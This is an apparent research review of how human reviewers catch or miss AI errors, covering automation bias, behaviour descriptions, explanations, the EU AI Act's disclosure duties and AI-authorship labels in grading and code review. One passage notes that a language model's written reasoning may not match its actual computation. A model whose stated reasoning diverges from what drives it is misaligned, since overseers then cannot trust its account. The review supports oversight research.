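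Practice intended to teach people when to trust the AI reduced their reliance on it without making that reliance more appropriate. People who saw the AI's weaknesses early in the practice underestimated how good it was. The choice of examples may have contributed, because the AI's advice was wrong in four of the eight, and anyone who took that as typical would have concluded that the AI was right only half the time.

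Reliance fell, but not specifically where it should have. He and colleagues did not test the lesson about unfamiliar data, because the reviews that people judged all came from one collection and the practice concerned errors in general. People might do better with a clear rule that they can apply before they see any errors, such as "the model learned from hotel reviews, so be careful with restaurant reviews".

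### What European law expects of disclosure

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies partly on disclosure to make human oversight work. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to give the organisations that use them instructions describing each system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include relevant information about the training data and how well the system performs on particular groups of people.

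Article 14 requires providers to design and supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

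The two articles could work against each other. The Act counts emotion recognition as high-risk, so a real Emotion Reader AI would probably need instructions of this kind. Chen and Sundar's results suggest that if those instructions truthfully described the labels as accurate, overseers would become more willing to follow the system, even after seeing it fail on Black faces. Article 14 addresses that tendency by making overseers aware of it. If this works like the general warning in Vicente and Matute's experiments, it will only partly help.

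Of the items Article 13 lists, performance on particular groups looks more useful to an overseer than a description of the training data. Most participants in the 2025 experiments could not infer the likely errors from skewed data, but many recognised bias once they saw its results. Overseers who read that the system misreads happy Black faces four times as often as happy white ones would know which outputs to check without having to make that inference.

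## Reviewers told which kinds of mistake a model makes

Most people who saw skewed training data could not work out which errors it would cause. Developers who have tested a model can spare reviewers this work by telling them where it fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements behaviour descriptions. One of their examples is that a filter wrongly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time. A reviewer who reads this knows to check marketing emails flagged as spam, but still has to work out which flags are wrong.

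### Descriptions attached to the items they concern

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people online for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's behaviour. The researchers told everyone who saw the answers that the AI was 90% accurate.

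The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could choose how many answers it got wrong. Each person labelled 30 items, and the AI got eight of them wrong. Seven of those errors were in two small groups of items that the descriptions covered.

| Items | AI errors | Fake reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, not described | 1 | any | any | any |
| 5, described | 3 | under 50 words | clouds and glaciers | cactus wrens and house wrens |
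| 5, described | 4 | more than three exclamation marks | meadows and golf courses | red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

Each description appeared next to the item it concerned. A description might give the AI's accuracy on that type of review, or warn that the AI confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time. Participants therefore didn't have to remember the description or notice that it applied, which reviewers at work often have to do.

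The researchers controlled what people believed about the model's faults and knew where every error was. They could have counted errors caught and false alarms separately, but they reported accuracy, which combines the two.

On fake reviews, people working alone were right 56% of the time. Those with the AI and descriptions did about 14 points better, slightly below the AI's 73%. On birds, people with descriptions beat those working alone by about 8 points and also beat the AI. On satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, and neither form of help made a significant difference.

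These comparisons are with people who had no AI. Isolating the effect of the descriptions requires comparing the two groups that had the AI, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three tasks. But with only 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### When a named fault is easier to correct

Descriptions significantly improved accuracy on only one of the six groups of items they covered, the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than both people who had no AI and people who also saw the description. So people could already tell the woodpeckers apart, but the AI's wrong answers misled them, and the description offset the harm.

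There was less to correct in the satellite images. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't need a warning because they could see for themselves that the AI had mistaken a golf course for a meadow.

The result for fake reviews is more puzzling. The researchers suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it. Yet each review is either fake or genuine, so reversing the answers of an AI that is right 20% of the time makes them right 80% of the time. People who were given the descriptions got about 70% of the reviews right. They could have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading any, by reversing the AI's answers on the ten reviews the descriptions covered and following it on the other 20.

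Perhaps participants took "20% accurate" as a reason to ignore the AI and judge the reviews themselves. That works for woodpeckers, which people can tell apart, but participants' own judgement of fake reviews was barely better than chance. A description like this can make reviewers more willing to flag the named items, but they usually have to be able to see what is wrong with those items on their own.

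People may also need practice before they can use a description. In the task of spotting fake reviews, people given descriptions started about as accurate as people given only the AI's answers, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each review.

### Directing attention

Descriptions can also help by telling people when to look for errors. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told operators how an automated system's reliability depended on context, and measured their failure detection and eye movements. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites Bagheri and Jamieson's work as evidence that operators are more likely to neglect a highly reliable aid when nobody has explained its behaviour.

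A difference in reliability is not always enough to make people watch the less reliable system more closely. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays. If each display handled the same number of events, 60% of the failures would have been on the least reliable one, which got only about a third of their attention.

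The participants also failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. As with the sonar aid, only a false alarm gives people something to inspect. Telling people when the automation misses things should therefore be particularly useful, because it can prompt them to look when nothing else would.

Attention matters most when people have several things to do. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators who had other tasks monitored an automated aid less well when it was highly and constantly reliable. When monitoring was their only task, the aid's reliability made no difference. They also report that putting the automated display in the middle of the screen did not solve the problem. Operators can have a display in view while thinking about another task.

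### Limitations that raise trust

A developer can disclose a real weakness without helping users find any errors. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's predictions of whether skin lesions in images were melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person saw 15 predictions, each with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the image areas that had influenced it.

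Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, while other groups saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction even though the lesion was the same.

On a scale from 0 to 100, trust in individual predictions averaged about 67 in the group without examples and 73 in the group that learned about the limitation. People also estimated the AI's accuracy about 6 points higher after the disclosure.

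The warning itself may not have caused the increase in trust. People who saw the same mix of examples without the warning had an average trust score of about 71, not significantly different from either of the other two groups. The examples could therefore account for most of the effect, perhaps by making the system more familiar. People may also have trusted the system more because its developers seemed candid.

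The warning was hard to use in any case. Participants learned that the AI was fragile, but not which of the 15 predictions to doubt. They saw only one version of each image, so they couldn't check whether rotating it would change the prediction.

Ventura and colleagues asked people for ratings instead of having them accept or reject predictions, so higher trust doesn't necessarily mean that people would miss more errors. They also found no evidence that trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, since participants didn't find out which predictions were right.

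### Practice that lowers reliance

He and colleagues gave participants feedback in a debugging exercise, where they practised finding faults in an AI's advice about hotel reviews. Yet participants' average accuracy fell from 67% before the exercise to 63% after it. The AI was right 80% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it.

The cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first answer show what went wrong. Each review was either genuine or deceptive, so either the person or the AI had to be right. The table shows how often people kept their first answer.

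| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 62% | 64% |
| After the exercise | 70% | 61% |

Even before the exercise, people who disagreed with the advice could barely tell whether it was good or bad. They kept their own answers about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. After the exercise, they rejected more of the correct advice but no more of the wrong advice. If the exercise had only made them more suspicious, they should have rejected more of both.

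These figures are uncertain because the AI was wrong on only two of the ten reviews in each round, which gave each person few chances to resist bad advice. The changes also did not differ significantly between the groups, one of which had judged the same eight practice reviews without any feedback. The decline might therefore have happened without the exercise.

In the group that practised on the AI's worst examples first, the share of people's own mistakes that they corrected when the AI disagreed fell from 43% to 29%. He et al. suspect that people's overconfidence in their own ability added to the effect of seeing the AI's weaknesses early. But participants had underestimated the AI from the start. Before the exercise, they thought it was right on about six reviews in ten, and their estimates barely changed afterwards.

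The exercise also dealt with errors in general, so it gave people a reason to doubt the AI but no way to decide when.

### The cost for errors nobody named

A description that does identify a type of error could make reviewers miss errors of other types. They might spend less time on everything else, as in the earlier example of the reviewer with ten minutes, or come to trust the model more where the description gives no warning.

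Cabrera and colleagues believe they saw this increase in trust. They attribute much of the improvement in accuracy to the 20 undescribed items, where they think people followed the AI more because its faults now seemed limited to a few known cases. Compared with people working unaided, those with the AI alone did about 14 points better on the undescribed hotel reviews, and those who also had descriptions did about 21 points better. However, the researchers report no significant difference between the two groups that had the AI, so the evidence for this effect is weaker than their discussion suggests.

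If people did rely on the AI more, it helped their accuracy, because the AI was right on 19 of the 20 undescribed items. It would also have made them more likely to miss the AI's one error. A person who always followed the AI would score 95% on these items but miss that error.

The researchers did not analyse that one error separately, and the experiment was too small for such an analysis to have shown much. Each group had about 25 chances to catch an undescribed error, one per person. Reliably detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% would take about 385 chances per group.

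None of the three experiments with AI advice measured the trade-off. Ventura and colleagues did not count errors caught, and He and colleagues did not name a specific fault. A direct test would need many planted errors of both named and unnamed types, correct items to measure false alarms, and a comparison group given no description of the model's mistakes. It would also need some time pressure, because Cabrera's participants judged one item at a time, so a warning about woodpeckers took little attention away from the other birds.

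The result of such a test would also depend on its mix of errors. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, the descriptions covered seven of the eight errors, so a small loss on undescribed errors could hardly outweigh a gain on the described ones. The descriptions covered such a large share only because a third of the items came from groups on which the AI did badly, which brought its accuracy down to 73%.

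Suppose the AI had been 90% accurate, as participants were told, and its error rates on described and undescribed items had each stayed the same. Out of 1,000 items, about 77 would be of a described type, and 54 of those would be wrong. The other 923 items would contain another 46 errors. If a description raised the catch rate for described errors by 10 percentage points, reviewers would catch about five more of them. A 12-point fall in the catch rate for undescribed errors would cancel out that gain.

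How broadly a description is worded may affect this balance. One participant in the bird task, who had seen no descriptions, noticed that the AI usually got the main type of bird right but could get the subtype wrong. This rule covers the wrens and the woodpeckers, and would apply to any other closely related species that the AI mixed up. A reviewer warned only about woodpeckers might not think to check the wrens or those other species.

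### How descriptions go out of date

Reviewers wouldn't need descriptions of a model's faults if developers fixed them, but this is often difficult. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said fixing one problem could make a model start failing in unrelated ways. An update can therefore remove a fault reviewers know about and add one they don't.

The more useful a description of a model's mistakes is, the more harm it can do once it is out of date. If an AI is right on 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, a reviewer who always reverses its answers on them gets 80 out of 100 right instead of 20. If an update then raises the AI's accuracy on these reviews to 95%, a reviewer who keeps reversing its answers gets only 5 right. A vaguer warning to take care with such reviews would have helped less before the update but done less harm after it.

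A description of a model's mistakes can mislead reviewers after their company switches to a different model. Suppose the reviewers have learned that their language model rarely guesses when it lacks a fact. On 100 questions it can't answer, it gives five wrong answers and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. If the company switches to a model that guesses half the time, 100 such questions will produce 50 wrong answers, and reviewers who still rely on the old description will have little reason to look for them.

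Cabrera and colleagues suggest giving users new descriptions whenever a model changes, and their experiment offers some support for this. In the satellite and bird tasks, people with descriptions were more accurate from the start than those who had to discover the AI's faults by working with it. In the fake review task, people with descriptions were not more accurate at first, so reviewers may still make mistakes with a new model while they learn to use its description.

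## Reviewers shown a model's explanations

An explanation describes how a model reached an answer, whereas a warning that it confuses two kinds of woodpecker describes its record. Explanations are meant to help reviewers follow the model's steps and notice a wrong one. Developers can show a model's inner workings, such as the formula behind a price estimate, or show which features of the input mattered most to one answer, such as by highlighting words in a text. Language models can also write out their reasoning, but the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer, and some kinds of training change what a model writes without changing what it does.

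Explanations differ from facts about training. A formula that adds $350,000 to an apartment's price for each bathroom came out of training, but it doesn't show which sales the model learned from. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, classify both such formulas and facts about training as global explanations, which describe a model as a whole, while local explanations concern a single answer. They report that some studies found that model cards, which describe a model's training data and known biases, reduced automation bias, while others found no effect.

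The experiments below are only indirectly relevant to this report's question because they varied explanations, not beliefs about training. But they recorded what people did when the model was wrong.

### A formula in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. In the first, about 1,000 people had a model's help and 252 did not. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its predictions alone or its formula as well. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed.

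After ten practice apartments, people went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. The two-feature model priced apartments at $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. One of the test apartments had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the model priced it at $1,516,000. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but few buyers would value two extra bathrooms that highly. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000.

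People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it. Yet on the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw only its answers. The difference, estimated from the paper's variance figures, was about $37,000, or 2% of the model's price. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, found a difference in the same direction of about 4%. The effect is small, and on the two-bathroom apartment the groups did not differ significantly in how close they stayed to the model's price.

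Having a model at all did more harm with the two-bathroom apartment. People with a model priced it less accurately than people without one, although the model had helped them price ordinary apartments.

People who saw the formula followed the model's price more closely than the others did only where it was badly wrong. On the ordinary apartments, they departed from it at least as much as the others. This pattern looks like a loss of sensitivity to the model's errors rather than a change of criterion.

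### Why people overlooked the extra bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is information overload, since people busy with the numbers in a formula may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who knew the formula could predict the model's high price, and they had that price in mind when they made their own estimate. People who saw only the answers seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower price.

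In the third experiment, people priced all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and seeing the formula then made no significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. Either cause could explain this. The fourth experiment didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction, so they couldn't anchor on that guess, but those who saw the formula still did worse. Anchoring therefore can't be the whole cause.

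The fourth experiment also gave some people a message in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved estimates overall, and among people who saw it, showing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take this as support for information overload. The result is consistent with that explanation, but the message would help anyone who had overlooked the bathrooms, including people who stopped looking because the formula seemed sensible.

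The researchers had used the formula to design the traps. They saw that it added a large sum for each bathroom and would therefore overprice a small apartment with several. The formula helped them look for the model's weak points, but it hindered participants who were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee. A reviewer who gets a formula might therefore do better to study it before starting, write down where it should fail, and then put it away.

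### Flaws in written reasoning

Unlike a fixed formula, a language model writes new reasoning for each answer, and that reasoning can contain its own mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether people notice such mistakes. Each of 800 people saw one image with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest contained one planted flaw: an omission (a missing step that the verdict depended on), a contradiction, or a hallucination (an invented detail).

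People said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar ones. The d′ values in this table are again rough and pooled.

| Reasoning | Flagged as flawed | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% (false alarms) | | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.7 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
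| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.4 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were by far the hardest flaws to detect, as they were for the AI systems in Litvak's study, probably because a missing step leaves no text to object to. Some people may also have noticed the gap but thought the step too obvious to state. Omissions were also the most common flaw in untampered reasoning from six AI models.

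People's trust in the system correlated strongly with their agreement with the verdict (0.82). Those who missed a planted flaw trusted the system about as much as those who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23), while those who caught one trusted it less (1.99). The researchers did not control who caught the flaws, so this doesn't show that catching one lowers trust. People who disliked the verdict may have both trusted the system less and looked harder for flaws.

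Some evidence for this comes from how often people flagged errors when the verdict matched the label in the dataset the situations came from, and how often they did when it didn't match.

| Reasoning | Flagged when verdict was right | Flagged when verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict was wrong, reviewers caught more of the planted errors and also raised more false alarms. They seem to have become more willing to object to the reasoning, but no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. However, reasoning that reaches a wrong verdict arguably does contain an error, even if nobody planted one. Either way, reviewers are most likely to miss a flaw when they already accept the conclusion.

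Park and colleagues also varied the tone. People flagged errors 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, with words like "might", and 40.5% when it was confident, with words like "definitely". The researchers conclude that people scrutinize confident wording less. But these rates seem to cover sound reasoning as well as flawed reasoning, since the rates for flawed reasoning alone would average closer to 58%. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to flag anything, including sound reasoning.

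When AI models did the same checking, their catch rate depended heavily on the instructions. Asked in general terms whether there was an error, they caught 31% of omissions. Given a list of error types, they caught 79%, with a false-alarm rate of 20% in both cases. A prompt specifically about omissions raised the catch rate to 90% but the false-alarm rate to 50%. So the list improved the models' sensitivity, while the narrower prompt mostly lowered their threshold for reporting an error. The researchers did not test the list on people.

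### Do explanations increase over-reliance?

Researchers in this field use "over-reliance" to mean accepting an AI's wrong answers, which for a reviewer means missing errors. Many earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them spot its mistakes.

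In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed that advantage by choosing items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 users judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a short argument written by a person.

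The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate without explanations and 88% accurate with them. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For example, if an AI is right on 84 of 100 items, and explanations lead people to accept one more of the 84 right answers and one more of the 16 wrong ones, their overall accuracy doesn't change, but they miss one more error.

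Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by about 5%. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, and they learned after each one whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier experiments used explanations that were too much work to check. Reading an argument for an answer to a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so people may as well ignore the explanation and either solve the problem or accept the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues' data fit this. Among people who said they used the explanations, 17% used them to check the AI's answer on reviews,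 but only 2% did on the logic questions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, and fewer still when the explanations were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for correct ones.

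Suppose a reviewer believes that one answer in five is wrong and would spend ten minutes to avoid missing an error. The reviewer would then spend up to two minutes checking an answer rather than accept it unread. If solving the problem takes one minute, the reviewer will solve it and won't need an explanation. If solving the problem and checking the explanation each take five minutes, the reviewer will accept the answer unread. If solving takes five minutes but checking the explanation takes one, the reviewer will check the explanation. The explanation prevents missed errors only in this last case.

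A reviewer who believes that only one answer in twenty is wrong expects to lose an average of half a minute by accepting an answer unread, so even the one-minute check won't seem worthwhile. An overstated reliability figure could therefore cancel the benefit of a good explanation.

A quick check must also be able to reveal the error. Anyone could verify the sum behind the three-bathroom apartment's price, but they would learn only that the model had followed its formula. Highlighted words have a similar weakness. If an AI calls a negative review positive, the highlights will fall on praise that the review really does contain. Explanations should reduce missed errors when people would otherwise accept the answer, when checking is quick, and when a wrong answer produces a visible fault in the explanation.

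### Steps that a reviewer can correct

A concept bottleneck model is designed to make such faults visible. It first predicts whether an input has certain features that people can recognise, called concepts, and then calculates its answer from those predictions alone. A model that identifies sparrows might predict that a bird has a white throat and no stripes on its chest, and use this to name the species. If the photograph plainly shows stripes, the reviewer can correct that prediction and see whether the answer changes.

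In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 people. Of these, 363 decided whether emails were fraudulent and 342 told apart two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, and those with AI help saw a model that was right on eight. The table shows how often people were right overall.

| | No AI | AI's answer only | Answer and concepts | Concepts they could edit |
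|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In both tasks, people who saw the concepts were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the answer. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This reduction in missed errors is uncertain because each person saw only two wrong answers and the difference barely reached significance.

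Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when they are easy to identify, like the markings on a bird. But the improvement on wrong answers came from the emails, where the concepts were vaguer, such as whether a message applied time pressure. For sparrows, the groups did not differ significantly when the model was wrong.

People's edits to the concepts better support the researchers' conclusion. With sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrong findings and 5% of the right ones, a d′ of about 1.2. With emails, they changed 22% of the wrong findings and 9% of the right ones, a d′ of about 0.6. They were therefore better at spotting mistakes about markings than about tone, but they left most mistakes of both kinds unchanged.

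About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Without them, the group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. But the remaining people had chosen to edit, and may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the higher accuracy, because leaving out people who never edited made no such difference with emails.

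### Experts doing their own work

Most of these participants were members of the public working online, often at tasks they would never do otherwise. Ziadeh and Knoche think this accounts for much of the automation bias in the literature. In their survey, nine studies of AI explanations found such bias and four did not. All four that found none had experts doing tasks from their own work. Of those that found it, five used online workers with no stake in the task, and two gave experts tasks that weren't part of their jobs. Three had experts doing realistic work, and found much weaker bias. (These add up to ten, so the survey's count is slightly off.)

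We would expect this difference if reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Mistakes matter more to a doctor with a real patient than to someone labelling cases for a small fee, and a doctor can often judge the case from the data without an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues' result on pay suggests that the stakes alone have some effect.

But the survey can't show that expertise protects people, because the studies also differed in other ways. Most of those that found bias asked for predictions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, which are harder to check than a diagnosis. Some of the online workers also had a reason to care about mistakes. Bansal and colleagues paid theirs for each correct answer, with a bonus that nobody could earn by always following the AI. Experience also did not protect the professional recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study.

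## Graders and programmers told that an AI did the work

Reviewers often know only that an AI did the work, perhaps from a note beside a student's grade or a line in the description of a code change. They have no formula, list of faults or reliability figure to go on. A belief about who did the work is the crudest kind of belief about training, but it is easy to study. Researchers can show everyone the same work and change only its supposed author, so that any difference in the results comes from the label.

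### Harsh grades and lenient grades

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. The grade was too harsh for about half the teachers, who saw work with four correct answers that deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, who saw work with one correct answer that deserved a 2. The teachers then entered their own grade.

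The table shows the average number of points between the teachers' grades and the deserved grade. The figures in the last column are adjusted for differences between the teachers and include a 95% confidence interval.

| Suggested grade of 5 | From a colleague | From an AI | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (work deserved 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient (work deserved 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

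A teacher who left the harsh grade of 5 unchanged would be three points off. If every teacher had either left it or corrected it fully, the averages would mean that 46% left it when it came from a colleague and 53% when it came from an AI. Many teachers chose something in between, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the effect. Most of the error appeared whichever label the grade had, even though the teachers could have worked out the right grade from the list in front of them.

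The label mattered only when the grade was harsh. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and so let the AI's harsh grade stand. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people don't give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt. After grading, the teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. In the researchers' analysis, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers analysed them one at a time.

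The ratings don't fit well with the explanation that teachers deferred to whichever grader seemed more able. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the grade was harsh, although the difference was smaller than for lenient grades, so by that explanation they should have deferred more to the colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this gap between what teachers said and did was the most surprising finding. Another problem is that teachers rated the grader after deciding whether to change the grade. As the news site Silicon Canals points out, a teacher who has just let a grade stand has a reason to think well of whoever gave it.

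Another possible explanation is that teachers expect software to follow fixed rules. Whether the grade was harsh or lenient affected their ratings of the colleague but not of the AI, and Goulas and colleagues infer from this that people see algorithms as rule-based. Teachers may therefore see a harsh grade as a mistake if a colleague gave it, but as the result of a strict marking scheme if an AI did. A scheme that gives half marks for one right answer in five is harder to imagine, so a lenient grade would look wrong whoever gave it.

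The result for lenient grades is also less certain than it sounds, because its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A separate test found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades, which is some evidence for the asymmetry. But teachers may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10, which could have hidden an effect of the label.

No teacher saw a correct grade, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. The AI label may have made teachers less willing to change any grade, right or wrong. If the AI is usually right, this change in criterion would also stop teachers from wrongly changing many correct grades.

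The label had a significant effect on harsh grades among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It had no significant effect among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree, science and mathematics teachers, or those less confident with technology. Some of these differences between groups could be due to chance. The teachers as a whole leaned against letting AI grade, with an average willingness of −1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5.

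### Effort and attitudes to AI

The teachers had to enter a grade whether or not they agreed with the suggestion, so disagreeing took no extra typing. In many review jobs, disagreeing does take extra typing, and Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this affects which suggestions people reject. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", which the researchers had prepared themselves, and people had to say whether it was correct.

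Half the participants had to type the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. Beck and colleagues present this as a drawback of the added effort, but accuracy was no lower, at 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it. That difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The requirement seems mainly to have made people want more evidence before rejecting a figure, because rejecting one took more work.

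The researchers also varied whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how people judged the other seven. People who overlooked the early errors had no reason to think worse of the AI. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no meaningful difference.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but raised more false alarms. This agrees with the finding that the AI label affected teachers who were confident with technology, if confidence goes with a favourable view of AI. But the researchers measured these attitudes and did not try to change them, so sceptical people may have differed in other ways that made them better at the task.

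The mix of right and wrong figures also favoured the sceptics. Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57% and someone who accepted everything 43%. If sceptics caught ten percentage points more of the errors but also rejected ten points more of the correct figures, their accuracy would rise by about 1.4 points in this experiment. It would fall by 9 points with an AI that is wrong one time in twenty.

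The kind of error mattered much more than any of this. People caught 82% of the errors where the AI seemed to have misread a digit, and about 77% of those where it took a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the rules for which figures counted, although the rules were on the screen. On one table, only 21% of people accepted the AI's correct figure, which they could recognise as correct only if they knew how companies account for purchased electricity.

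Everyone in this experiment was told that the figures came from an AI. The results therefore show how people who believe this differ from one another, but not how they would have treated the same figures from a person.

### Repairing code that an AI really wrote

Programmers might benefit more than teachers did from being told that an AI did the work, because an AI's bugs can be unlike a person's. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair three Java programs. One found a path through a grid of numbers, one was a calculator and one managed a zoo. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on a language model, had written parts of each program, using instructions the researchers chose because they led it to make typical mistakes. The programs had 12 bugs in total.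 The researchers told half the participants at the start that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its origin.

The informed programmers completed 97 of 168 possible repairs (57.7%) and the uninformed ones 75 of 168 (44.6%), a difference of about one and a half repairs per person. A difference this large would arise about 4% of the time if the information had no effect (p = 0.04). The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

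Of the 14 uninformed programmers, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI wrote the code, so most of the group did not share the informed group's belief. The three who did realise probably made the difference between the groups slightly smaller.

The researchers tracked participants' eyes and their actions in the programming software. The figures in this table are averages per task.

| | Informed | Uninformed | p |
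|---|---|---|---|
| Time with eyes fixed on a point | 254 seconds | 207 seconds | 0.050 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.042 |
| Uses of tools for tracing code | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.078 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.093 |

Several of these differences are weak on their own. But the researchers compared 23 measures of behaviour, eye movements and workload, and nine had a p-value below 0.1, when chance alone would produce about two. Some of the measures overlap, so the evidence is weaker than it looks, but it suggests that the informed programmers worked harder and searched more.

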